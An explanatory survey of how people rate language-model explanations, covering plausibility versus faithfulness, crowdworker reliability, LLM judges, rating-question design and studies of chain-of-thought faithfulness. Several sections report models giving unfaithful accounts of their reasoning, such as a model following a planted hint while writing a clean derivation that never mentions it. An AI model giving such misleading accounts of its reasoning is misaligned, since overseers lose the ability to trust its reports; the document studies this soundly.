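# How people rate model explanations: scales, faithfulness judgements and the reliability of crowdworkers

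## What are people asked to judge when they rate a model's explanation?

In research on language models, an explanation is a text or other display that someone offers as the reason for a model's output or as a description of one of the model's parts. It may be a sentence in plain English, a set of coloured words, or a short label for a single unit of the network. Researchers very often evaluate explanations by asking people to rate them. Many of these raters, also called annotators, are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and usually have no training in machine learning.

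The qualities that raters score differ from study to study. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, asked 48 people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that an explanation was trustworthy and that it was coherent. In *Vichara* (2026), a study of software that predicts the outcome of Indian court appeals, legal experts scored clarity and "linking", the strength of the connection between the facts and the predicted outcome. Other researchers ask only whether an explanation is acceptable. All of these are judgements about the text, and they don't necessarily reveal anything about the model that produced it. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from treating them as judgements about the model too.

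### An example from SNLI

An instance is one input together with the model's answer and the explanation to rate. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The premise describes a "Dark-haired man wearing a watch and oven mitt" who is "about to cook some meat in the kitchen". The hypothesis is "A man is cooking something to eat." The gold label, the answer the dataset records as correct, is entailment.

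Two explanations accompany the pair. A crowdworker wrote one for e-SNLI, which adds human-written reasons to the dataset. It says "Meat is cooked in a kitchen, and is a food that you eat", and adds that "Using an oven mitt implies you're about to cook with hot utensils". GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, produced the other: "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat." Two of three raters preferred GPT-3's explanation.

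A strict reader could object to both explanations, because neither addresses the fact that the man is only about to cook, while in the hypothesis he is already cooking. Wiegreffe and colleagues told raters to treat the gold label as correct even if they disagreed with it, because in pilot studies they had found it hard not to give explanations lower ratings when they thought the answer was wrong.

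### Kinds of explanation

Both texts about the cook are free-text explanations, which give reasons in ordinary sentences and may use facts from outside the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts the systems that produce them by the order of their steps. A model may choose an answer ŷ from the input x and then write an explanation z from both (p(z | x, ŷ)). It may instead write the explanation first and answer from it, or learn to produce the two together. GPT-3 did none of these in the cooking example, because its prompt contained the gold label, which is the answer supplied by the dataset. It wrote its explanation from the input and that label, without predicting an answer itself.

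Highlight explanations score each input word by importance and display the highest-scoring words. One way to score a word is to delete it and measure how much the model's output changes. For the cooking pair, a highlight might mark "cook" and "meat" in the premise and "eat" in the hypothesis. In Sun's example, a fact-checking claim that mentions the Rodney King riots, the highlighted words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Single words don't show the connections between parts of the input, so some methods score pairs of phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County" in Sun's example.

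A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers introduced the technique mainly to get better answers. For the cooking pair it could run: "The man is about to cook meat. Meat is food. So he is making something to eat. Entailment." Even though the steps come before the answer, a coherent chain may be a rationalisation rather than a record of how the model got there. Chains of thought are also not sharply distinct from free-text explanations. Wang and colleagues, for example, obtained what they call natural language explanations by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

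A neuron description explains part of a model rather than an answer, so raters have no answer to agree or disagree with. A neuron is one of the many small units in a network, and it takes a numerical value, its activation, on each piece of text. A person or another model looks at passages where the activation is high and writes a phrase that describes the neuron, such as "words about preparing food". The natural question for raters is whether the phrase fits the passages they see, but a phrase can fit those passages and still be wrong about others.

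### Convincing, faithful, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two criteria that earlier work had often mixed. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Sun adds utility, which is how much the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as deciding correctly whether to accept the model's answer.

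GPT-3's sentence about cooking does reasonably well on plausibility, with two raters out of three on its side. Its faithfulness is another story. When Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 label SNLI pairs itself, it was right 46% of the time, against 33% for guessing. They then compared its explanations for pairs it had labelled correctly with those for pairs it had got wrong, and on most qualities the ratings barely differed. In other words, GPT-3 often supplied a good-looking reason for an answer it would not have given. A text of that kind cannot be an account of how the model reached its own answer, however well it reads. (Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement can only ever measure plausibility.)

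Raters can also reject an accurate explanation. A crude model might answer "entailment" whenever the same noun occurs in both sentences. An accurate explanation of its answer on the cooking pair would be that the word "man" occurs in both. Most raters would rightly reject this as a bad reason for the answer, even though it describes exactly what the model did. An engineer would find it more useful than either of the explanations from Wiegreffe and colleagues, because it lets them predict that the model will also answer "entailment" when the hypothesis is "A man is asleep."

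An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that explains its answers with heat maps, which colour words by their importance. The system colours random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the colours have nothing to do with how the model decided. The example is extreme, but any link between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect.

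The difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one matters most when someone acts on the explanation because they take it for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it. If the reasons are convincing but unfaithful, the judge is arguably worse off than with no reasons, because without them the judge would have kept some doubt. A convincing but unfaithful explanation might be harmless in a language lesson, where a student only wants to know why one sentence entails another.

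### How a crowdsourced study runs

Wiegreffe and colleagues recruited raters on Mechanical Turk from five English-speaking countries, accepting only workers who had completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate above 98%. Applicants took a paid exam of up to 18 questions in the format of the real task, and qualified if at least 11 of their answers matched the researchers'. For SNLI they also had to pass a test on the sentence-pair task. Those who qualified saw an instance with its gold label and either chose between two explanations or answered questions about one. Each choice took about 30 seconds and paid $0.12, in line with a target of $15 an hour. Three people rated each explanation. The researchers recorded the time spent, removed the ratings of anyone who worked implausibly fast or whose removal clearly improved agreement, and had others redo the work. They then combined the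 three ratings, either by averaging them or by counting an explanation as acceptable only if all three raters accepted it. They reported the results over 250 instances per dataset, along with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance.

Other studies differ in almost all of these settings. Wang and colleagues recruited native English speakers without requiring any knowledge of explainability, gave each 15 explanations and collected at least two ratings per explanation. The legal experts in *Vichara* rated 100 explanations, 25 from each of four models. Researchers can use "human evaluation" in an abstract to mean any of these arrangements.

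### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same instances agree. Validity is how far a rating measures the quality the researchers want to measure. Removing raters who disagree with the others raises measured agreement, but it does not show that the remaining raters are right.

Raters can agree perfectly and still be mostly wrong. For example, a separate program could write sensible reasons, all about food and kitchens, for the answers of the crude model that looks for a shared noun. Three raters might read ten of these texts and judge whether each one shows how the model reached its answer. If they all say yes to the same eight and no to the other two, which happen to contain grammatical mistakes, they are right about only those two, and for a bad reason, because the correct answer is no in all ten cases. The same ratings might have been valid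 if the question had been whether the text reads well. Validity therefore depends on how researchers use a rating as well as on the raters. Reliability is still worth having, because if the three had answered at random, their ratings could not have measured anything.

Wang and colleagues found a case of agreement without validity. They studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and had both people and large language models (LLMs) rate the resulting explanations. The LLM judges generally agreed with one another, especially on coherence, where kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was mostly above 0.69. Their agreement with the human raters was weak, sometimes negative, and never statistically significant. The LLM ratings were therefore consistent, but they apparently did not measure what people meant by coherent or trustworthy. The explanations differed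 little in quality, which makes this a hard test, and the researchers suspect that the LLM judges relied on surface features such as fluency and length.

### Why researchers ask people at all

Human ratings are expensive and slow to collect, and for years the obvious alternative was to compare a model's explanation with one that a person had written. BLEU and ROUGE, metrics borrowed from research on translation and summarisation, count the words and word sequences that two texts share. In the cooking example, GPT-3's sentence and the crowdworker's explanation share no two-word sequence, so a score based on such sequences is zero, yet most of the raters preferred GPT-3's version.

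Larger comparisons also found that automatic scores match human ratings poorly. *e-ViL* (2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations for tasks with images. The highest correlation was 0.293, where 1 means identical rankings, and on one dataset BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the ratings. Newer scores such as BERTScore, which compare meaning through a language model's internal representations, did somewhat better. But in *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), both BLEU and BERTScore agreed with human votes on grammar but not on whether an explanation was sufficient or concise. The human-written text is also an imperfect standard. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites evidence that crowd-written explanations often leave out part of what would justify the answer.

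These results are old, but newer studies support the finding about overlap. Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, had people grade model answers to 50 statistics questions. The grades for the quality of the step-by-step explanations had almost no rank correlation with BLEU (Kendall's tau = 0.08) or BERTScore (−0.01). In *Vichara*, legal experts preferred the explanations of a different model from the one with the best automatic scores.

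LLM judges, which receive the explanation and a set of instructions and return a score, now do better than overlap measures on many tasks. The three judges that Nagarkar and colleagues tried reached 0.21, 0.46 and 0.52 on the same measure, and these were small models, so stronger ones may well do better. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.693 between LLM and human ratings, though for charts and tables that show which features drove a prediction, not for free text. Other findings are less favourable. Wang and colleagues got weak results, and *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) concludes that LLM judges could not yet replace human ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) studies explanations of circuits, which are groups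 of components that work together inside a model. The researchers dropped one of their scores from the official benchmark after people and LLM judges agreed on it only moderately (kappa 0.48). *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026) reports that LLM scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. A judge that works for one kind of explanation may fail on another, and only comparison with human ratings can reveal this.

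Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique*. Those in industry said automated judges are almost always the default for open-ended text because human ratings take too long. One professor described a compromise in which people rate a small part of the data and their ratings are compared with the automatic scores. A team may then rely on a few hundred human ratings to decide whether to trust the scores on many thousands of explanations. If the raters misunderstood what they were judging, that mistake carries over to all of those scores.

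## Can a person tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model?

Jacovi and Goldberg think people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Their guidelines advise researchers not to use human judgements of explanations when evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model would not need an explanation. To judge faithfulness, raters would have to compare the explanation with the process that produced the model's output, and they don't know that process. They must therefore be comparing the explanation with something else, most likely their own idea of a good reason for the answer, so their ratings measure plausibility.

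Jacovi and Goldberg object to gold labels on similar grounds. An explanation method should work for a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and someone who judges with the correct answer in mind is likely to judge what the model should have done rather than what it did.

The argument applies even to careful, trained raters. An expert who sees only the question, the answer and the explanation is in the same position as a crowdworker. The argument could still fail if a rater can reject an explanation without knowing the model's process, or if the rater knows or can work out enough of that process to judge whether the explanation is faithful.

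### What an explanation has to match

The first premise supposes that there is something definite to compare the explanation with. In a language model the process is a calculation over billions of numbers, and no English sentence could match it line by line. When Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the field in 2020, they found no agreed definition of a model's reasoning process. Researchers relied on three assumptions instead:

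- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without endorsing them, and the first is easy to doubt, because a pupil who multiplies and a pupil who has memorised the times tables give the same answers. But each assumption leads to a test. Using the second, a researcher could change "man" to "woman" in both sentences of the pair about the man cooking meat. If the model still answers "entailment" but its explanation switches from food to oven mitts, the explanation fails the test.

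Such tests are better at catching unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones, because one bad case is enough to fail an explanation, but nobody can check every possible input. Similarly, if a model answers "entailment" and the explanation argues for "contradiction", a rater can reject it as an account of that answer without knowing how the model works. If the explanation argues for "entailment", the rater learns very little about whether it is faithful, because a made-up reason would also support the answer. The first premise therefore holds for judgements that an explanation is faithful, but has exceptions for judgements that it is unfaithful.

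### Can readers work out the process from a chain of thought?

The second premise looks weakest for chains of thought. Each new sentence, and finally the answer, depends on the text so far, so part of the process might seem to be there on the page. A careful reader could then see which steps did the work. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. (Goldberg is the same Goldberg.)

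They had two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths questions, and split the resulting 30 texts into sentences. To find out what a sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. In symbols, the target sentence s_t depends on an earlier sentence s_c if

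M(q, s_1 … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s_1 … s_{t−1} without s_c),

where q is the problem, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always took its most probable next word, so random variation could not explain a difference. Another language model scored how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only the clear cases at either end of the scale.

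Levy and colleagues then recruited 80 people on Prolific, all with a degree and English as their first language. Each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a maths problem and the model's reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Deleting exactly one of the four would change the target, and the participant had to say which. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin after the deletion. The researchers preregistered the study by publicly filing the design and analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis later.

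Participants got 29.0% of the questions right on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds per question and had a cash incentive to do well, but taking longer did not help.

Pooling the answers helped a little. The most popular answer was correct on 40% of all questions. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer. Levy and colleagues report in their introduction and results section that this shared answer was correct on 40% of those questions, or 10 of the 25. Their abstract gives 42%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions.

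Participants' results differed a lot between the two models, although Levy and colleagues call the failure universal. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts, clearly better than guessing, and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, worse than guessing. A score below chance from 80 people suggests that some wrong options were attractive.

One of the Qwen-3 questions shows how that can happen. In the problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target sentence is "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." The correct option was "Seattle has 20 sheep", but most participants chose the earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. Their choice is sensible, since the calculation uses that fact, but the model repeats the fact immediately before the target, so deleting the first mention makes no difference.

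The definition of dependence covers only how deleting one sentence affects the meaning of one later sentence, the target. When two sentences carry the same information, deleting either may change nothing, and then neither counts as a dependency even if the model uses both. The problem also remains in the model's context, so deleting sentences that restate it often has little effect. The definition excludes the sentence just before the target, where a reader would expect the closest connection, because a model that has lost its last sentence will write it again.

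Some of the dependencies it does count have little to do with the maths. In a question about discounted glasses, the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?", depends on the opening, "Okay, let's see." Without that opening, the model states the total instead of checking its work, and it's hard to see how any reader could have known that.

Low scores on this test show that people are bad at predicting what happens when a sentence is removed from the text, but they don't prove that people misunderstand how the model got its answer in any sense they would care about. Still, a rater who agrees that a chain shows how the model reached its answer presumably has some belief about which steps mattered, and in this experiment such beliefs were usually wrong.

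Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, reached a similar result with a different definition of faithfulness. They changed the model rather than the text, training it to forget the content of one step and measuring how far the probability of its original answer fell. Fifteen master's and PhD students who knew the field then rated 100 steps from 1 to 5 for how well each supported the model's answer. The correlation between the ratings and the fall in probability was 0.15, rising to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely.

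Only one student rated each step, so noise probably lowered these figures. The students were also asked about support rather than faithfulness, and they may have answered that question well, since a step can be an excellent reason for an answer without having affected the model that gave it. But a researcher who used the support ratings to find the steps that affected the model's answer would have done little better than picking at random.

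### FaithCoT-Bench and the case for visible traces

In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts in the reasoning of language models read more than 1,000 chains of thought and labelled each one faithful or unfaithful, a practice Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. The chains came from four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answering questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. The experts' instructions were to judge whether a chain reflected the model's internal reasoning, and included a warning that a chain with mistakes can still be faithful. The experts saw only the question, the chain and the final answer.

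The experts labelled the chains in three rounds. In the first, each expert labelled every chain alone, rated their confidence and, for chains they judged unfaithful, noted the reason and the steps at fault. In the second, they discussed the cases where they had disagreed or felt unsure, and turned recurring patterns into a list of eight signs. In the third, they checked each other's labels against the list until they agreed, and threw out the cases they couldn't settle.

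Four of the eight signs suggest that the model started with its answer and reasoned backwards to justify it. The chain focuses on the chosen option and neglects the rest, doesn't clearly explain why the other options fail, changes earlier conclusions to fit the answer, or makes confident claims without support. The other four suggest a break in the reasoning: skipped steps, unexplained reversals, weak or irrelevant reasons, and chains that are mostly incoherent. Skipped steps were the most common sign, at 24% of the total, followed by one-sided explanation at 20%.

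Shen and colleagues report a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. These values are very high, but they measure agreement after the experts had talked through their differences and discarded the hardest cases, not how often two experts working separately would give the same label.

Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning. They argue that unfaithfulness often leaves visible traces in the text, which can be judged in place of the reasoning itself. Surprisingly, one of the two works they cite for this claim is the paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. The approach is reasonable in principle, since doctors diagnose diseases from symptoms, but someone must first have checked that the traces occur with unfaithfulness.

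The published examples don't settle this, because the experts' reasons are all about the text. One chain answers a question about what "coma" originally stood for. It says the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it did not originally stand for anything. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. A reader could just as well find it coherent, since a word with a Greek root isn't an abbreviation. In another case, the experts' reason was that the chain jumped without explanation to an answer about a passage on ancestor worship. The text does skip a step, but the model may have skipped it too, in which case the explanation is accurate on that point.

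Unfaithful chains of thought can also have no visible flaws. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) shows two chains that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the same algebra problem. Without a hint, the model answers E. When the prompt includes a hint that points to B, the model writes a tidy derivation of B and never mentions the hint. An expert who followed the FaithCoT-Bench instructions would have no reason to object to the second chain.

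Angdembay and colleagues also compared the experts' labels with a test that removes steps from a chain and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. Researchers usually assume that a faithful chain contains steps the answer depends on. The test scored 0.349, where 1 would mean it ranked every faithful chain above every unfaithful one and 0.5 would mean its ranking was random. The chains that the experts considered unfaithful therefore tended to influence the answer more than those they considered faithful.

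The comparison shows that the experts' labels and the removal test can't both be measuring the same thing in the way their users intended, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can find the answer again when a step is removed, whereas one that relies on a rationalisation cannot. If so, the removal test is a poor standard for faithfulness.

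The experts also labelled chains unfaithful more often when the answer was wrong. In the released data, 69% of the unfaithful labels belong to chains with wrong answers, although only 39% of the chains have wrong answers. (The counts in Shen and colleagues' own paper give 52% and 33%.) Angdembay and colleagues found that whether an answer was wrong predicted the experts' label about as well as or better than every purpose-built measure they tried, except a language model that read the same text as the experts. Models may well be less faithful when they are wrong. It's also possible that wrong answers come with worse-looking reasoning, and that the experts marked it down despite their instructions. The labels alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

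The FaithCoT-Bench labels probably capture whether a careful expert finds the reasoning coherent and thinks it supports the answer. This is useful to know, and many chains of thought fail on it. Shen and colleagues leave the question of whether the labels reflect the model's process to future work with methods that look inside the model.

Ordinary readers would also have to notice the signs that an explanation is unfaithful. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used 400 moral scenarios with pictures and planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in chains of thought about them. People often missed the errors when they agreed with the conclusion, and a confident tone made them miss more. A study that relies on visible signs needs raters who look for them even in explanations they like.

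### When the researcher knows the cause

A researcher can test explanations against one thing they understand about a model's answer because they arranged it, just as engineers check a thermometer in melting ice because they already know what it should read. Jacovi and Goldberg's remark about people who understand the model overlooks this kind of partial understanding.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested faithfulness by giving 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to match the hint, which showed that the hint had influenced it. A faithful chain of thought should then mention the hint. Young used software and language models to check for this, but a person could do it too, because the experiment has already established the hint's influence and the rater only has to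 see whether the text acknowledges it.

Whether a chain acknowledges a hint depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. A chain may mention the hint in passing, or dismiss it and then follow it anyway. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same cases and got overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people, two of the classifiers hardly agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.06). The rate also depends on which text is examined. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' thinking texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of their final answers, so raters who see only the final answer would form a much worse impression of the same models.

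Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text has to leave things out. With three small models, the hint test marked at least 80% of chains as unfaithful. Replacing those chains with three dots changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so at least some of the chains affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

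They also had the models write many chains for each question. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the prompt's formatting. The first result suggests that some omissions are due to luck or selection. This doesn't help users much, though, because they normally read one chain and act on it.

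When a planted hint changes a model's answer and the chain of thought omits it, a person can fairly judge the explanation unfaithful, though how serious the omission is remains open to argument. If the chain does mention the hint, the person can confirm only that the explanation is accurate about that one cause, because the rest of it may still be wrong.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

So far "faithful" has meant true to the model. Raters who see the word in a question may interpret it differently, and two of the other meanings are much easier to judge.

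Suppose a model reads the leaflet for a sleeping pill, and a user asks whether they can drink wine with the pill. The model answers "no" and explains that the leaflet warns of extra drowsiness with alcohol. Three raters judge whether the explanation is faithful. The first finds the warning in the leaflet and says yes. This rater is judging faithfulness to a source document, the usual meaning of the word in summarisation research. The second says yes because extra drowsiness is a reason to answer "no", which is a judgement of consistency with the model's answer. The third tries to decide whether the warning led the model to its answer, but can't tell from the leaflet, the answer or the explanation. The model might answer "no" to every question that mentions alcohol and still give the same explanation.

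The three verdicts can also differ in other ways. If the leaflet contains no such warning, the explanation misdescribes the document but is still consistent with the answer. It might also be faithful to the model, if the model relied on a warning it had made up.

A rater needs the document to check the first meaning, but only the answer to check the second. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) checked the second in *ACORN*, a collection of 3,500 explanations with human ratings. Their raters read an explanation and answered the question "Which answer does it justify?" by choosing one of the possible answers or none. The researchers could then compare that choice with the answer the explanation was supposed to support. Because raters choose an answer themselves, they can't just agree with one they are given.

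Brassard and colleagues take a mismatch between explanation and answer as a sign that the explanation is unfaithful to the model's reasoning. This is a fair reason to reject an explanation, because a text that argues for another answer can't be the model's full reasoning for this one. A match shows only that the explanation and the answer are consistent. GPT-3's sentence about cooking would pass easily, even though GPT-3 wrote it for an answer that came from the dataset. Most of the explanations in ACORN have no model reasoning behind them, since people wrote about 2,000 of the 3,500 and a model only polished the wording of another 500. For those, the question could measure only consistency with the answer.

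A study that reports "faithfulness" ratings may have measured any of the three. The label doesn't show which, so it helps to check the exact question and what the raters saw on screen. If they never saw a source document and knew nothing about what caused the answer, they could have checked consistency at most.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg also criticise the habit of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation leaves out information about the process it describes, so any method of explanation will diverge from the process on some inputs. Every method therefore fails an all-or-nothing test, which doesn't help someone choose between two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg want a way to say that a method is faithful enough for a particular use.

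They suggest looking for degrees of faithfulness in two places. A method may be more faithful for some models and tasks than for others, for example for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. It may also be more faithful for some inputs than for others, whether those are groups of similar inputs or single ones.

Whether faithfulness comes in degrees doesn't determine whether raters should answer a yes/no question or use a five-point scale. Yes/no judgements can be combined into a graded score, just as an exam made up entirely of right-or-wrong questions can produce a mark out of 100. And a five-point scale doesn't help a rater who can't see how the model works. A "3" might mean that the explanation seems half right, or that the rater has no idea.

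Yes/no verdicts turn into a degree when there are enough of them. If v_i is 1 when explanation i passes a test and 0 when it fails, the degree of faithfulness over n explanations is

F = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n) / n.

Suppose a model usually answers "entailment" when two sentences share a noun, and an explanation method always gives the shared noun as the reason. A researcher establishes the real cause of 100 of the model's answers and finds that the explanation is correct for 90 of them. Each explanation is judged either correct or incorrect, so F, the fraction that are correct, is 0.9. If 50 of the sentence pairs are short and the method is right about all of those, it scores 1.0 on short pairs and 0.8 on long ones. These scores show the degree of faithfulness across the input space, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, without anyone having to rate explanations on a scale.

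Young's study records, for each case, whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranges from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the results are grouped by type of hint instead, the lowest rate is 35.5%. A buyer could use these results to find out which model is more open about a certain kind of influence, but not whether chains of thought are faithful in general.

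Measured faithfulness depends on whether researchers count whole chains of reasoning or individual steps. Tutek and colleagues treat a chain as faithful if making the model forget at least one of its steps changes the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B on a set of science questions, 64% of chains were faithful by this definition, but only 24% of individual steps changed the answer when forgotten. A reader who sees "64% faithful" could easily misread this as meaning that about two thirds of what the model wrote mattered to its answer.

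## How is a rating question about an explanation built?

Suppose a researcher shows raters the sentence pair about the man in the kitchen, along with GPT-3's explanation ("Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat"), and asks, "How good and faithful is this explanation, from 1 to 5?" The average of their answers would be hard to interpret. The question combines two qualities in one grade, so a rater who likes the explanation but doubts that it describes GPT-3's reasoning can't express both judgements. "Good" could refer to the explanation's grammar, its truth or how well it supports "entailment". One rater's 3 may also be another's 4, because nobody has told them what the numbers mean.

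### Repairing the question

The researcher first has to give the quality being rated a clear, measurable definition, a step that Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, calls operationalisation. In his example, someone who claims that a new explanation method helps users detect false predictions "better" could define "better" as accepting fewer of the model's incorrect predictions. For the cooking pair, the researcher might decide that a good explanation gives a reader enough to see why the answer is "entailment". The question shouldn't use the word "faithful", because the raters can't see GPT-3's process and the answer came from the dataset anyway.

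The next choice is what to show raters. They need the premise, the hypothesis and the answer to judge whether the explanation gives enough information. Grammar can be judged from the explanation alone, and the rest could distract them. If they also see the crowdworker's explanation about oven mitts, they will probably judge GPT-3's explanation by comparison with it.

A rating question can ask specifically, "How much information does the explanation give to justify the answer?" Wiegreffe and colleagues used almost the same wording, with the answers "not enough", "enough" and "too much". This wording is better than "Do you agree that the explanation is sufficient?", which invites people to agree.

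Each answer option also needs a written description. For example, "not enough" could mean that a reader who believes the explanation would still need another fact to reach the answer. Brassard and colleagues wrote such guidelines for each level of a five-star rating.

Examples then show raters how to apply the descriptions. In one example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, the question is where a lantern is likely to be if it is not for sale, and the answer is "house". Raters saw two explanations, "A house has lanterns" and a longer one about people keeping furniture, such as lanterns, at home for personal use. They were told that the longer one is better because it deals with the words "not for sale". Such examples probably make ratings more consistent, but raters also learn the researchers' preferences from them, in this case for explanations that cover every part of the question.

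Finally, the researcher tries the question on a few people and revises it. For the cooking pair, a pilot might well reveal a split over the word "about". Some raters would answer "not enough" because the man hasn't started cooking, while others wouldn't notice or wouldn't mind. Either view is defensible, but the researcher has to choose one and tell the raters. The finished question might look like this:

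> The answer is "entailment". Assume this is correct, even if you disagree. How much information does the explanation give to justify it?
>
> - Not enough: a reader who believes the explanation would still need another fact to reach the answer.
> - Enough: a reader who believes the explanation could reach the answer.
> - Too much: the explanation would justify the answer just as well without some of its statements.
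>
> Ignore small differences in timing between the two sentences.

Real studies follow the same process. Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote three or four versions of their questions, until they had raised agreement between raters as far as they could. Brassard and colleagues ran trial rounds, clarified their guidelines and added answers to questions workers had sent.

Agreement between raters is a convenient target when revising a question, but a risky one, because the easiest way to raise it is to ask about something simpler. For example, raters would agree almost perfectly on whether an explanation mentions food. Revision also has limits. When 17 people took the first version of Wiegreffe and colleagues' qualifying exam, they matched the researchers' answers on between 5 and 14 of the 18 questions, with a median of 11.

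### The GPT-3 study and its seven qualities

Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to know whether the 2021 version of GPT-3 could write explanations as good as those in existing datasets. Besides SNLI, they used CommonsenseQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Crowdworkers had written two sets of explanations for it, CoS-E and the later, more carefully written ECQA.

The researchers first asked raters to choose between two explanations. GPT-3 learned the task from a few example explanations in its prompt, which the researchers wrote themselves after finding that crowd-written ones led to worse results. Raters preferred GPT-3's explanation to the one from CoS-E in 78.9% of comparisons. Against ECQA, the results were nearly even, at 45.7% for GPT-3 and 44.5% for the crowdworkers. On SNLI, raters preferred the crowdworkers' explanations by 49.6% to 40.7%, so the cooking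 example, where GPT-3 got two votes out of three, goes slightly against the trend.

Choices like these don't show why raters made them. Many explanations in CoS-E are fragments. Its explanation of why applying for a job results in being employed is "being employed applying for job", which a rater might reject for its grammar alone. The researchers therefore ran a second study in which raters judged each explanation separately on seven qualities, including overall acceptability.

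Raters first saw the explanation on its own and judged whether it was true and grammatical. They then saw the question and its answer, and could no longer change their earlier ratings. Next they judged whether the explanation contained anything new, whether the new information was relevant and whether there was enough of it. Earlier studies had often combined these three judgements into one rating of "informativeness", which Wiegreffe and colleagues considered too coarse. Raters who found nothing new skipped the question about amount and, on CommonsenseQA, the question about relevance as well.

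The researchers asked about acceptability in a separate run, then measured how strongly the other six ratings correlated with it. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Quality | What raters judged | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Is the statement grammatical? (yes, no) | 0.31 |
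| Generality | Can its truth be judged without more information? (yes, no) | 0.25 |
| Support for the label | Is the new information relevant to justifying the answer? (yes, no) | 0.22 |
| Factuality | Is it generally false, sometimes or partially true, or generally true? | 0.17 |
| Amount of information | Is there not enough, enough or too much? | 0.16 |
| New information | Does it add anything not stated in the question and answer? (yes, no) | 0.05 |

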